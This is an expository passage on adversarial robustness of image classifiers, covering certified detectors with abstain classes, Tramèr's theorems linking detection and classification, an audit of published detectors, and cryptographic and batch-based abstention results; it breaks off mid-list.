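A proof of robustness against an attacker has to cover every point in the ball, including those no search has visited. Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021), in *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection*, build such a proof into a network with an extra abstain class, because adaptive attacks had defeated most earlier detectors.

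They rely on interval bound propagation, the technique of *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018). It tracks the range of every value inside the network while the input varies over the L-infinity ball:

1. Give each pixel the range from x − ε to x + ε, with midpoint μ = x and half-width r = ε.
2. For a layer with weights W and constants b, the new midpoints are Wμ + b and the new half-widths are |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights.
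3. Apply the ReLU function to both ends of each range.
4. Repeat up to the last layer.

The true outputs always lie inside the final ranges. The calculation needs only about two forward passes, but the ranges are often much too wide because the method ignores how the values depend on one another. Suppose two units compute the same quantity, which varies between −0.2 and 0.2. Their difference is always 0, but the interval method gives it a range of −0.4 to 0.4. This extra width builds up from layer to layer.

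An ordinary certificate requires the correct class y to beat every wrong class k over the whole ball. With an abstain class a, it is enough that, at every point, either y or a beats k:

$$\min_{x'\in B}\ \max\big(z_y(x')-z_k(x'),\ z_a(x')-z_k(x')\big)\ \ge\ 0 \quad\text{for every } k\ne y$$

where the z are logits. Suppose the correct logit ranges from 1.0 to 4.0, the abstain logit from 2.0 to 3.0 and a wrong logit from 0 to 1.8. The correct class alone might lose, since 1.0 is below 1.8, but the abstain class always beats the wrong one. The classifier may refuse some perturbed versions of the image, but it never gives that wrong label.

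At every input, one of the two classes can also beat a wrong class even if neither does so on all inputs. Suppose the last layer computes z_y = h and z_a = 1 − h from a value h between 0 and 1, and a wrong class has a constant logit of 0.4. Neither z_y nor z_a is always above 0.4, but one of them is always at least 0.5. The verifier can prove this by bounding a weighted average of the two logits from below, since the larger of two numbers is never below their average. Equal weights give exactly 0.5 here, and in general the verifier searches for the weights that give the best bound.

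The training loss has three parts:

$$L = L_{\text{robust}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{abstain}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{natural}}$$

$L_{\text{robust}}$ is the worst-case cross-entropy for the correct class. $L_{\text{abstain}}$ is the worst case over the ball of the smaller of two losses, one for the correct class and one for the abstain class. The method computes each of these two losses with the other class left out of the softmax, so that a high score for one class does not raise the loss for the other. $L_{\text{natural}}$ is the ordinary loss on clean images. Training replaces the two worst-case terms with upper bounds from the interval method, so lowering the loss also improves what the method can prove.

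The abstain class gives better certified robustness than interval training without it, especially for large perturbations, but lowers clean accuracy. Chen and colleagues note that interval training makes it hard to keep clean accuracy high, and that Sheikholeslami and colleagues therefore raised the weight on clean images, λ₂, to 2 on MNIST and 2.9 on CIFAR-10, with λ₁ at 1. The certificate also allows the classifier to reject clean images, so a tester must check separately that the unperturbed image gets its correct label.

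The gain may depend on the interval bounds. Chen and colleagues trained networks on the same loss but searched for the worst cases with PGD, which gives no proof. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the total robust loss was 53.3%, worse than the 50.0% for adversarial training with a confidence threshold. The loss stayed at 53.3% whatever penalty they set for rejecting a perturbed image, so the network had probably learned to use its abstain class very rarely.

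### Several abstain classes

One abstain class may not be enough, because the perturbed versions of many different images may share nothing that a single output can detect. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* extends the method to M abstain classes. An image is certified if, at every point in the ball, the correct class or one of the M abstain classes scores higher than every wrong class.

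In principle, a network with one abstain class and an extra layer can do the same as a network with several abstain classes, since the extra layer can take the maximum of several detectors. But the extra layer also loosens the interval bounds. In a small demonstration with 400 data points, a two-layer network with two abstain classes used them to certify 14 points and failed to certify 13. An equivalent three-layer network with one abstain class used it to certify 8 and failed to certify 21.

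Adding abstain classes alone did not help, because training sent all the adversarial examples to a few of them and left the rest unused. The paper calls this model degeneracy and adds a regularisation term to the loss that spreads the examples over all the abstain classes. With this term, compared with a single abstain class, the share of test images that the verifier could prove safe rose by more than 5% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on MNIST, at similar clean accuracy.

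Some of the apparent lack of robustness in certified networks comes from the verifier, which may fail to prove that a safe image is safe. A tighter method, β-CROWN, looks for ReLU units that could be either on or off within the ball and treats the two cases separately. Each such unit can double the number of cases, so twenty of them can give about a million. This is too slow to repeat at every training step, but a designer can train with interval bounds and use β-CROWN to check the finished network.

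## Why detecting adversarial examples is nearly as hard as classifying them

Chen and colleagues gave an ordinary classifier a reject option by rejecting every input near a change of label. In 2022, Tramèr proved that the reverse conversion is also possible. A classifier with a reject option that never accepts a wrong label on perturbations up to size ε can be rebuilt into one that always answers and is right on perturbations up to ε/2. Researchers have tried for years to build robust classifiers that always answer, with limited success, so anyone who reports an excellent detector is also reporting progress on that older problem. However, the proof does not account for computing time, and researchers disagree about how much this matters.

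### From a detector to a classifier

A detector here means a classifier that may reject an input instead of labelling it. Let α be the share of clean inputs that it mislabels or rejects, and β its robust risk with detection at distance ε. Theorem 4 shows that this detector can be turned into a classifier that mislabels at most a share α of clean inputs and has an ordinary robust risk of at most β at distance ε/2.

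The new classifier handles an input x̂, which may or may not come from an attacker, as follows:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it gives a label, answer with that label.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, search the ball of radius ε/2 around x̂ for any point that the detector accepts, and answer with the label of that point.
3. If the ball contains no such point, answer with a random label.

Suppose inputs are single numbers, with a genuine input at 0 and ε = 8. The detector accepts the right label between −1 and 1, rejects all other inputs between −8 and 8, and accepts a wrong label just beyond 8. If an attacker moves the input to 4, the detector rejects it. The classifier then searches within 4 of this point, from 0 to 8. The only accepted points in that range are between 0 and 1, so it gives the right label. If the attacker had moved the input to 5, the search would have covered 1 to 9 and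 might have returned the wrong label at 8.5.

The proof starts with clean inputs. The classifier copies the detector whenever the detector answers, so it makes no mistake on a clean input that the detector labels correctly. Now suppose that it gives a wrong label ŷ to some x̂ within ε/2 of a genuine input x. There are three ways this can happen:

1. The detector itself gave x̂ the label ŷ. It then accepted a wrong label within ε/2 of x, which is also within ε.
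2. The detector rejected x̂, and the search found a point x′ that the detector accepts as ŷ. By the triangle inequality, $d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat{x}) + d(\hat{x},x') \le \epsilon/2 + \epsilon/2 = \epsilon$, so the detector accepts a wrong label within ε of x.
3. The search found nothing and the classifier guessed. But x lies within ε/2 of x̂, so the search covered x as well, and the detector must reject the clean input.

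In all three cases the detector also fails on x, so the classifier's robust risk cannot exceed β. The proof requires only that the distance satisfy the triangle inequality, so the theorem holds for every metric, including L-infinity, L2, L1 and L0. Case 3 also shows why Tramèr's measure counts a rejected clean input as a failure, because a classifier built from a detector that rejects everything would only guess.

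Tramèr compares the construction to decoding in error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits 000 for "no" and 111 for "yes", and noise may flip some digits. The receiver can detect up to two flips, because two flips never turn one codeword into the other. The receiver can correct only one flip, by choosing the nearer codeword. For example, 010 is correctly read as 000, but two flips can turn 000 into 011, which would be read as "yes". In general, a code that can detect a number of errors can correct half as many. The clean image corresponds to the codeword, and the adversarial example to the noisy message. The detector can recognise that a message is damaged, and the search finds an undamaged one nearby.

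Proven limits on classifiers carry over to detectors in the same way. Tsipras and colleagues (2019) showed that, for certain tasks, any classifier with high clean accuracy must have a robust risk of at least some β at distance ε. A detector with the same clean accuracy and a robust risk below β at distance 2ε could be converted into a classifier that breaks this limit, so the limit also applies to detectors at 2ε. (Tramèr writes ε/2 here, but Theorem 4 supports only 2ε.) Results on how much data robust learning needs also carry over, but results on how much computation it needs do not, because the constructed classifier may be extremely slow.

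### From a classifier to a detector

Theorem 5 is the converse. A classifier with robust risk β at distance ε/2 yields a detector whose clean risk and robust risk with detection at distance ε are both at most β. The detector runs the classifier on the input x̂, then searches the ball of radius ε/2 around x̂ for any point the classifier labels differently. It rejects the input if it finds one and otherwise returns the classifier's label.

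The detector accepts an input if the classifier gives the same label to every point within ε/2 of it, and rejects it otherwise. If the classifier labels every point within ε/2 of a genuine input x correctly, the detector accepts x with the correct label. The detector also cannot accept a wrong label ŷ at any x̂ within ε of x. To do so, the classifier would have to give ŷ to every point within ε/2 of x̂, including the midpoint between x and x̂. But the midpoint is also within ε/2 of x, where the classifier gives only the correct label. This detector is a special case of the construction by Chen and colleagues, with a rejection radius of half the attack budget.

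Theorem 5 is less general than Tramèr states because its proof needs a midpoint between two inputs. A midpoint always exists for L-infinity, L2 and L1, but it may not exist when distance counts changed coordinates. The three-digit code is a counterexample. Majority vote corrects any single flip, which covers every change within a distance of 3/2, but no detector can be robust to three flips, because they turn 000 into 111, which is also valid. Theorem 4 is unaffected because it needs no midpoint.

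The two directions also differ in clean accuracy. The classifier from Theorem 4 is at least as accurate on clean inputs as the detector it came from. The detector from Theorem 5 labels a clean input correctly only if the original classifier was robust there. In Tramèr's comparison, the best CIFAR-10 classifier trained without extra data labelled 79% of images correctly under L-infinity attacks of 4/255. Theorem 5 turns it into a detector with 79% robust accuracy at 8/255, but this detector rejects or mislabels 21% of clean images, which is far from the 1% operating point of Stutz and colleagues.

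A certified classifier allows a fast approximation of the ideal detector. The approximate detector outputs a label if the verifier can prove that the label is constant within ε/2, and otherwise rejects the input. The verifier sometimes fails to prove this for safe inputs, so the approximate detector rejects more clean inputs than the ideal one.

### The factor of 2 in a linear model

In a linear model with two classes, anyone can calculate both distances by hand. Let m be the margin, meaning the log-odds in favour of the correct class, which is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant. The model is right when m is positive, and its confidence is $1/(1+e^{-|m|})$. A confidence threshold τ is the same as accepting an input only if |m| is at least

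$$t = \log\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}$$

An L-infinity attacker with budget r lowers m the most by moving every input value by r in the direction that hurts. This costs the model r‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the L1 norm of the weights, the sum of their absolute values. To get a wrong label, he must push the margin from m down to 0. To get a wrong label accepted, he must push it down to −t. The model therefore withstands attacks up to these sizes:

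$$r_{\text{classify}} = \frac{m}{\lVert w\rVert} \qquad r_{\text{detect}} = \frac{m+t}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

A clean input passes the threshold only if m is at least t. So m + t is at most 2m, and the option to refuse at most doubles the distance. With τ = 0.95, t is 2.94. If ‖w‖ = 100, the results for inputs with different margins are:

| Margin m | Confidence on the clean input | Classification survives up to | Detection survives up to | Gain |
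|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.94 | 0.95 | 0.029 | 0.059 | 2.00 times |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.040 | 0.069 | 1.74 times |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.060 | 0.089 | 1.49 times |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.100 | 0.129 | 1.29 times |

Every input that passes the threshold gains the same 0.029 in radius, so the relative gain is largest for inputs that only just pass. A stricter threshold increases the gain, but eventually the model starts to reject clean inputs. The input with m = 4 reaches a radius of 0.080 at t = 4, exactly double its original radius, and at any higher t the model rejects it even without an attack.

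In this model, a confidence threshold is equivalent to the construction in Theorem 5. Rejecting every input with |m| below t rejects every input within t/‖w‖ of the decision boundary, so a single division replaces the search. Deep networks lack this link between confidence and distance. An adversarial example close to the boundary can have a confidence of 1.000, as with the standard CIFAR-10 network of Hein and colleagues, and a threshold then does not help.

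Even if detection is "nearly as hard" as classification, it could still substantially improve robust accuracy, because accuracy can fall sharply when the attack distance doubles. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a small network trained with ten-step PGD classified 47% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 22% at 16/255. A detector that gained the full factor of 2 in distance could in principle reach 47% at 16/255, an increase of 25 percentage points. However, the detector from Theorem 5 would also label only 47% of clean images correctly.

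### A search that nobody can run

The classifier in Theorem 4 has to search a ball around every input that the detector rejects. For a CIFAR-10 image with 8-bit colours and ε/2 = 4/255, each of the 3,072 colour values has up to nine possible settings, so there are up to about 10²⁹³¹ images to check. A gradient search is much faster but may miss the accepted points. Wu and colleagues' search for a confident neighbour, which is close to this construction, removed only about a fifth of the errors.

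The construction needs no extra training data, though, because it uses the trained detector as is and changes only how inputs are processed at inference. It therefore preserves sample complexity, the number of training examples needed to reach a given error, but not computational complexity.

The implications of a strong detector therefore depend on whether slow robust classifiers should be easier to build than fast ones. People easily recognise slightly altered photographs, so we already know that some robust classifier exists. The theorem also gives an explicit method for building one, which uses the same data and an enormous amount of computing time for each answer. If that extra computing time cannot improve robustness, a detector with record results is as surprising as a classifier with record results.

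Tramèr thinks data is the real limit, mainly because of two results from Schmidt and colleagues (2018). They proved that robust classification needs more data, however much computation is available, for an artificial task with two classes drawn from bell-shaped distributions. They also found that adversarial training reaches 100% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 training images. The networks are therefore large enough to fit the attacks, but what they learn does not carry over to new images. Tramèr adds that the constructed classifier has unlimited time only when classifying an input, so it is presumably weaker than one trained with unlimited time.

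Later evidence partly supports both sides. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) summarises experiments in which CIFAR-10 robustness rose with dataset size and model size, then levelled off near 90%, partly because some attacked images also fool people. Larger networks take more computation, so the experiments don't show that data alone is the limit.

Defences that use extra computation on each input more closely resemble the constructed classifier. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2026) cites a 2022 study by Croce and colleagues, who tested such defences with adaptive attacks and found that none improved on defences that leave the network fixed. It also cites experiments by Zaremba and colleagues (2025), in which language models that reasoned for longer withstood many kinds of attack better. That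 gain disappeared when attackers could make the model reason less or divert its reasoning. For image classifiers, then, nobody has yet shown that extra computation at inference substitutes for data.

Bubeck and colleagues (2018) and Garg and colleagues (2020) built artificial distributions for which learning a robust classifier is computationally hard under standard cryptographic assumptions. Tramèr replies that human vision is robust on natural photographs, so some efficient process for classifying them robustly must exist. This is a good argument that such a process exists, but it doesn't show that a learner can find it quickly from 50,000 small photographs.

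If Tramèr is wrong that data, more than computation, limits robustness, the theorems still hold, but a strong detector seems less implausible. It would not be surprising for a slow classifier to be more robust than every fast one, or for a fast detector to imply such a classifier. Detectors would also become a promising research area, because they could offer robustness that no practical classifier can match. The only way to judge a detector would then be to attack it.

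### The audit of fourteen detectors

By Theorem 4, a detector with 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under L-infinity attacks of 8/255 implies a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, though possibly a much slower one. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached only 79% at 4/255, so most reviewers would doubt a report of 90%. A report of such a detector deserves the same doubt, even though rejecting an attack seems easier than classifying it correctly.

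Tramèr applied this test to fourteen published detectors. He converted each paper's results into robust accuracy with detection at distance ε, adding up separate error rates where necessary, and compared it with the accuracy of a leading ordinary classifier at ε/2. For MNIST and ImageNet he used adversarially trained classifiers from 2019, and for CIFAR-10 one from 2021. Two detectors appear twice because their designers tested them on two datasets.

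| Dataset | Detector | Attack size ε | Claimed accuracy with detection at ε | Classifier accuracy at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Grosse (2017) | L-infinity 0.5 | at least 98% | 94% |
| MNIST | Ma (2018) | L2 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| MNIST | Raghuram (2021) | L2 8.9 | at least 74% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Yin (2020) | L2 1.7 | at least 90% | 66% |
| CIFAR-10 | Feinman (2017) | L2 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
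| CIFAR-10 | Miller (2019) | L2 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | Raghuram (2021) | L2 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ma and Liu (2019) | L-infinity 4/255 | at least 96% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10 | Roth (2019) | L-infinity 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10 | Lee (2018) | L-infinity 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10 | Li (2019) | L-infinity 26/255 | at least 80% | 44% |
| ImageNet | Xu (2018) | L2 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
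| ImageNet | Ma and Liu (2019) | L-infinity 2/255 | at least 68% | 55% |
| ImageNet | Jha (2019) | L-infinity 2/255 | at least 30% | 55% |
| ImageNet | Hendrycks and Gimpel (2017) | L-infinity 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |
| ImageNet | Yu (2019) | L-infinity 26/255 | at least 7% | 5% |

Twelve of the fourteen detectors imply a classifier better than the one in the last column. The results of Miller and colleagues, for example, imply a classifier with 75% accuracy under L2 attacks of size 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. None of the twelve papers mentions such a breakthrough. Tramèr attributes most of the gap to weak testing, because most designers tried only fixed attacks that ignored the detector.

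Raghuram and colleagues report an even less plausible result for their MNIST detector, which they tested against L2 changes of up to 8.9. That is more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class. For a typical image, the attacker could submit a genuine digit from another class, and no detector could correctly reject it.

Tramèr describes the implied classifiers as "far superior to the current state-of-the-art". That description fits most of the table, but the gap is only 2 points for Yu, 4 for Grosse and 7 for Feinman. The true gaps may be larger, because Tramèr's sum of error rates understates what each paper claims.

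The test can expose exaggerated claims, but passing it does not show that a claim is sound. Roth and colleagues' detector, from *The Odds are Odd*, passes with 66% against 79%, yet Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated it and twelve other defences in 2020. Lee and colleagues' detector, which is based on the Mahalanobis distance, fails the test with a claimed accuracy of at least 81% at 20/255. When Stutz and colleagues attacked it at 0.03, less than half that distance, its robust error on CIFAR-10 was 94.1%.

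### Better classifiers since the audit

Robust classifiers have improved since 2021, so a detector's implied classifier now has to be compared with stronger ones. Most researchers compare robust classifiers on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), its CIFAR-10 lists contain 98 models for L-infinity attacks of 8/255 and 20 for L2 attacks of 0.5, none of them newer than 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks a very large network by Bartoldson and colleagues first on the L-infinity list. None of the half-distances in the audit's CIFAR-10 rows matches either budget, so the new scores can't directly replace the old ones.

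A classifier's robust accuracy never rises with the size of the attack, so results at one size can still be used to judge some detector claims at larger sizes. The best classifiers on the list label about three-quarters of CIFAR-10 images correctly at 8/255. Their accuracy can be no higher at 10/255 and 13/255, so the 81% and 80% that the detectors of Lee and Li imply at those sizes would still be records. Under L2 attacks of size 0.5, the leading scores are in the mid-eighties, so the 90% that Yin's detector implies at 0.85 would also be a record.

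The small gaps are the most likely to have closed. No current score is available for Feinman's case, an L2 attack of 1.35, but an improvement of 7 points since 2021, enough to close the gap, would not be surprising. The 2-point gap for Yu and the 4-point gap for Grosse could also have closed. Even if all three have, nine of the fourteen detectors would still imply a record. Xu's detector and the ImageNet result of Ma and Liu lead by 13 points, but only over classifiers from 2019, so those gaps are the next most likely to have closed.

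### Certified detectors and classifiers

Certified defences avoid the problem of weak attacks because their accuracy comes from a proof. Tramèr compared the certified classifier of Zhang and colleagues (2020) with the certified detector of Sheikholeslami and colleagues, both on CIFAR-10 with L-infinity budgets:

| Detector budget | Detector: certified accuracy | Classifier budget | Classifier: certified accuracy |
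|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37% | 4/255 | 39% |
| 16/255 | 32% | 8/255 | 33% |

Theorem 5 converts the classifier, which has 39% robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 4/255, into a very slow detector with 39% robust accuracy at 8/255. Sheikholeslami and colleagues come within 2 points of that figure with a detector that is fast enough to use. At double the budgets, 8/255 for the classifier and 16/255 for the detectors, the difference is 1 point.

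Tramèr takes the match as further support for his view that detection with current techniques gains about a factor of 2 in distance. He concedes that the reduction means less for certified defences. Given unlimited time, anyone can certify a classifier by checking every point in the ball, so computation helps here, and it would not be surprising if a slow classifier had a better certificate than any fast one. The close match is encouraging but may be partly luck, since the comparison rests on two pairs of numbers from one detector and one classifier. Verifiers for both have also improved since.

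### Applying the test to CCAT

Confidence-calibrated adversarial training came out in 2020 and was not part of the audit. Its most striking result was against attacks it had not trained on, so the same test is worth applying. Under L2 attacks of size 2 on CIFAR-10, its confidence-thresholded robust error was 52.2%, or about 48% accuracy. By Theorem 4, this accuracy should be compared with that of a classifier under L2 attacks of size 1.

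Tramèr's comparison classifier reached 66% at 0.85 and 36% at 1.35. A straight line between them gives about 57% at 1. Neither Tramèr nor Stutz and colleagues made this calculation, and the true curve may bend between the points, but CCAT's 48% is well below 57%. CCAT's result therefore does not imply a record-setting classifier and does not look suspicious.

Tramèr's robust risk is never lower than the thresholded error, so CCAT's accuracy on his measure is at most 48%, and the result still passes. The MNIST result also passes. CCAT's error of 11.9% under L-infinity attacks of size 0.4 corresponds to about 88% accuracy, and Tramèr's MNIST classifier reached 94% at 0.25, which is more than half of 0.4.

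However, CCAT's L-infinity results imply that its true L2 error is at least about 68%, so its L2 claim is exaggerated. The plausibility test misses this because it can only detect an exaggerated claim that implies better robustness than the best classifiers have.

### Patches, borders and other changes without a distance

Both theorems assume that the size of a perturbation is a metric, which is not true for some realistic attacks. An adversarial patch is a small square that the attacker can fill with anything, such as a printed sticker on a road sign. Its size is the number of contiguous pixels it covers. Suppose one patch changes the top left corner of an image and a second patch changes the bottom right corner. Each patch is small, but a single patch that contains both changes has to cover nearly the whole image. This violates the triangle inequality, which the second case in the proof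 of Theorem 4 relies on. A patch detector may therefore be much easier to build than a patch classifier, but Tramèr leaves the question open.

The proof gives a stronger result for the adversarial frames that Stutz and colleagues tested, where the attacker controls only the border of the image. Changing the border twice is still only a change to the border, so a search over all possible borders covers only images that the attacker could have made. A detector that is robust to frames can therefore be turned into a classifier that is robust to the same frames, without the factor of 2. It is also easy to build such a classifier directly, by cropping out the border before classifying.

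Tramèr considers an efficient version of the reduction implausible, at least with this approach, and he asks whether a similar result holds for defences that rely on randomness. His theorems also assume an attacker with unlimited computing power, so a detector that only has to stop attackers with realistic resources might not give a robust classifier.

### Detection and mitigation with limited resources

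Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, put limits on both sides and drop the distance. The attacker may submit any inputs at all, and each side has a fixed allowance of data and computation. They exchange three messages:

1. The defender trains a model and gives it to the attacker, but may keep some information private.
2. The attacker sends a batch of inputs.
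3. The defender responds.

In defence by detection, the defender keeps the model's answers and only decides whether to raise an alarm, while in defence by mitigation, the defender may also compute new answers, using fresh data if needed. In both, the model must make few errors on natural inputs (correctness), the defender must rarely raise an alarm on them (completeness), and any attacker within the allowed limits must either trigger the alarm or receive mostly correct answers (soundness).

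For classification, Gluch and Goldwasser proved that a detector can be turned into a mitigator and vice versa. A detector already counts as a mitigator if it returns the model's own answers together with its alarm. To turn a mitigator into a detector, the defender compares its answers with the model's and raises an alarm if many of them differ. Each input has only one correct label, so at least one of the two is wrong whenever they disagree. Both are nearly always right on natural inputs, so they seldom disagree there.

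Comparing answers does not work for generative tasks, such as writing text, because two different answers to the same input may both be correct. Gluch and Goldwasser used this fact to construct a task that a defender can protect by mitigation but not by detection.

In this task, each question has a level k and comes with a cryptographic proof that someone holds k different digital signatures. A valid answer is a proof for a level at least √k higher. Each natural example supplies signatures. Level k has probability 2⁻ᵏ, so high levels are rare. Half of the questions are encrypted with a scheme that allows calculations on encrypted data, so a model can answer them even though it cannot read their level.

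An attack on any detector goes as follows, as Gluch and colleagues set it out:

1. Take an easy question and encrypt it under a key that came with a natural example, so that the answer can be decrypted.
2. Ask the model, decrypt its answer and check that it is valid.
3. Use the answer as the next question, since every valid answer is itself a harder question.
4. Continue until the model gives an invalid answer, then submit the encrypted question that defeated it.

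Suppose the model trained on 10,000 examples. Ignoring constant factors, it can prove levels up to about 10,000. Each answer raises the level by at least the square root of the current level, so the attacker reaches the limit in at most about 200 rounds. Even if the defender's detector has much more data than the model did, he can't tell that a question is far too hard for the model, because it is encrypted and looks like any other.

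A defender who mitigates attacks doesn't need to know which questions are hard. The attacker has only a fraction of the defender's data and can't forge signatures, so his hardest question lies just beyond what the model can answer. The defender collects a few hundred more signatures from fresh examples, adds them to the ones he kept private from training, and extends the model's range enough to answer. He does this for every batch and never raises an alarm. The amount of extra data he needs grows only with the square root of the amount of training data.

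The result assumes that three cryptographic tools exist: encryption that allows calculations on encrypted data, short proofs that reveal only that a statement is true, and unforgeable signatures. Cryptographers widely believe that they do. However, the task is artificial, so the result gives little evidence about whether detection is easier or harder than mitigation for a real language model.

Tramèr's theorems concern small changes to a genuine input and require the detector to handle each input correctly on its own. Gluch and Goldwasser allow arbitrary inputs and judge them in batches. Their equivalence has no factor of 2 because there is no distance to halve. They also limit the computation of attackers and defenders, and neither result follows from the other. Both results contradict the common belief that detection is easier than classification. In Tramèr's setting it is easier by at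 most a factor of 2 in distance, and in the generative task it is impossible even though the defender can still produce a correct answer.

In the later paper with Struss, the three authors compare the resources of attackers and defenders in classification. They prove that for every task that a sufficiently small program can learn, either a single attack fools every defender who has roughly the square root of the attacker's resources, or a single published model with an alarm withstands every attacker who has roughly the square root of the defender's. The guarantees are weak. At one setting, the defence ensures only that the model's error on the attacker's batch is at most 54%, or that the alarm rate on the batch differs from the natural rate by at least 0.001, which a defender could notice only in a very large batch.

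## Settings in which refusing to answer provably helps

By Tramèr's Theorem 4, a detector that withstands changes of size ε can be turned into a slower classifier that always answers and withstands changes of size ε/2. The proof assumes that the rejection rule is fixed in advance, that the attacker can change an input only by a limited distance, and that the changed input keeps its original label. In some settings without one or more of these assumptions, a learner that may refuse to answer can do things that no learner forced to answer can.

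### Test inputs that arrive in a batch

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) lets an attacker who has seen the training data and the trained classifier replace any number of test inputs with anything. In return, the learner sees the whole batch of unlabeled test inputs before deciding which ones to answer.

The learner needs to be able to refuse, because otherwise it would have to guess on inputs unlike anything in training. It also needs to see the batch of test inputs before it sets its rejection rule. If the rule were fixed beforehand, an attacker who found one misclassified input that the rule accepted could submit it 10,000 times.

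The guarantee depends on how rich the class of possible classifiers is. A class shatters a set of points if its members can label those points in every possible way, and the VC dimension d is the size of the largest set it can shatter. For intervals on a line (positive inside, negative outside) d is 2, because no interval can mark the outer two of three points as positive and the middle one as negative. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that some member of the class gives the correct label to every input. Their algorithm, Rejectron, takes n labelled training inputs, n unlabelled test inputs and an error limit ε (here a share of the batch, not a distance):

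1. Train an ordinary classifier h that fits all the training labels.
2. Search the class for a classifier c that agrees with h on every training input and disagrees with it on as many of the still accepted test inputs as possible.
3. If c and h disagree on more than a share ε of the test inputs, reject every input on which they disagree, and go back to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and answer h(x) for every input that is still accepted.

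Step 2 needs only ordinary training. The learner builds an artificial dataset with n + 1 copies of each training input, labelled as h labels it, and one copy of each accepted test input with the opposite label. Disagreeing with h on a single training input then adds n + 1 errors, which is more than a classifier could avoid by disagreeing with h on every accepted test input.

Suppose the class is intervals, n is 100,000, ε is 5%, and every training label is negative, so that h answers "negative" everywhere. An attacker places 30,000 test inputs in a gap between two neighbouring training inputs. An interval around this cluster fits the training data and disagrees with h on 30% of the batch, so Rejectron rejects the gap. If the fullest remaining gap holds 4,000 test inputs, or 4%, Rejectron stops. Even if all 4,000 are positive and h gets them wrong, the error is within the limit.

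Errors do not exceed ε because the true labelling function f is in the class and agrees with h on the training data. If h were wrong on more than a share ε of the accepted test inputs, Rejectron could have chosen f in step 2 and would not have stopped.

Rejections are rare for honest inputs because Rejectron never rejects a training input, and honest test inputs come from the same distribution. Each round also removes more than a share ε of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds and the final rule cannot be very complicated. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of honest inputs that it rejects is at most

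$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{2d}{\epsilon}\log_2(2n)+\log_2\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

In the example, with δ = 1%, this is 1.4%. Setting the two limits about equal gives roughly $\sqrt{(2d/n)\log_2(2n)}$ for each, or 2.7%. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that no learner can do better than order $\sqrt{d/n}$ on every class. In ordinary learning, where training and test inputs come from the same source, the error is of order d/n.

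This does not contradict Theorem 4. The conversion in Theorem 4 takes a rejected input and searches its neighbourhood for one that the detector accepts. Rejectron's rule comes from a batch of inputs, and its guarantee covers the inputs in that batch, so the classifier may well mislabel an accepted neighbour that nobody submitted. The conversion also gives the rejected input its neighbour's label, which is justified only if both are versions of the same original input. Goldwasser and colleagues judge each answer by the true label of the input presented and assume nothing about the labels of its neighbours.

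The guarantee is also an average over the batch, so at ε = 5%, an attacker who cares about a single input among 100,000 may well succeed. If the attacker replaces the whole batch, the learner can reject all of it without breaking the guarantee, since only rejections of honest inputs count. Noise weakens the guarantee too. If the best classifier in the class has a 2% error rate, no learner can guarantee that errors and rejections of honest inputs are both below 5%.

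The bound is useless for deep networks on today's benchmarks. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, it exceeds 100% once the VC dimension passes about 1,500, and networks with millions of weights have VC dimensions far above that.

Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method on images of eight handwritten letters. They trained a classifier on 56,000 lower-case examples. Half of the test batch was honest, and the other half was 3,000 near-copies of one misclassified example of each letter, each differing in a single pixel. The simplified method trains a second classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs and rejects any input that is clearly from the test batch. At a suitable threshold, it made few errors and rejected few honest inputs.

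SelectiveNet, a 2019 network that learns when to refuse but does not see the test batch, had a 76.8% error rate. That figure must cover only the attacked half, since the network misclassified almost no unattacked letters. The test shows that repeated inputs can be detected from the batch. It didn't include an attacker who spreads his inputs out to resemble unattacked ones, and the simplified method has no proven guarantee against such an attacker.

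### An attacker who cannot choose his direction

*On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020) models an attack on a network's internal features, the activations just before the output layer. Small changes to an image can move these features a long way, so the attacker may move them any distance, but only within a random subspace through the original point, which is a line in the one-dimensional case. The true label stays the same, and the attacker knows everything about the defence.

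A classifier that must answer everywhere loses in this setting. Balcan and colleagues prove that for any such classifier there is at least one class whose inputs an attacker can nearly all defeat with probability of almost one half:

1. Draw a ball around the origin, so large that natural inputs all lie very close to its centre by comparison.
2. The classifier gives every point in the ball some label, so at least one class has at most half of the volume.
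3. Take a natural input of that class and centre an equally large ball on it. The two balls almost coincide, so a random point in the new ball has a wrong label with probability of almost one half.
4. The direction from the input to that random point is a uniformly random direction, which is exactly what the attacker gets. He only has to travel far enough.

How well the classes separate makes no difference, and neither does the shape of the decision boundary. The argument fails if the classifier may leave most of the space without a label, and the defence does this. It keeps the features of m training images and works as follows:

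1. Delete any training point that lies within a distance σ of a point from another class.
2. For a new input, find the nearest remaining training point.
3. If it is closer than τ, answer with its label. Otherwise answer "don't know".

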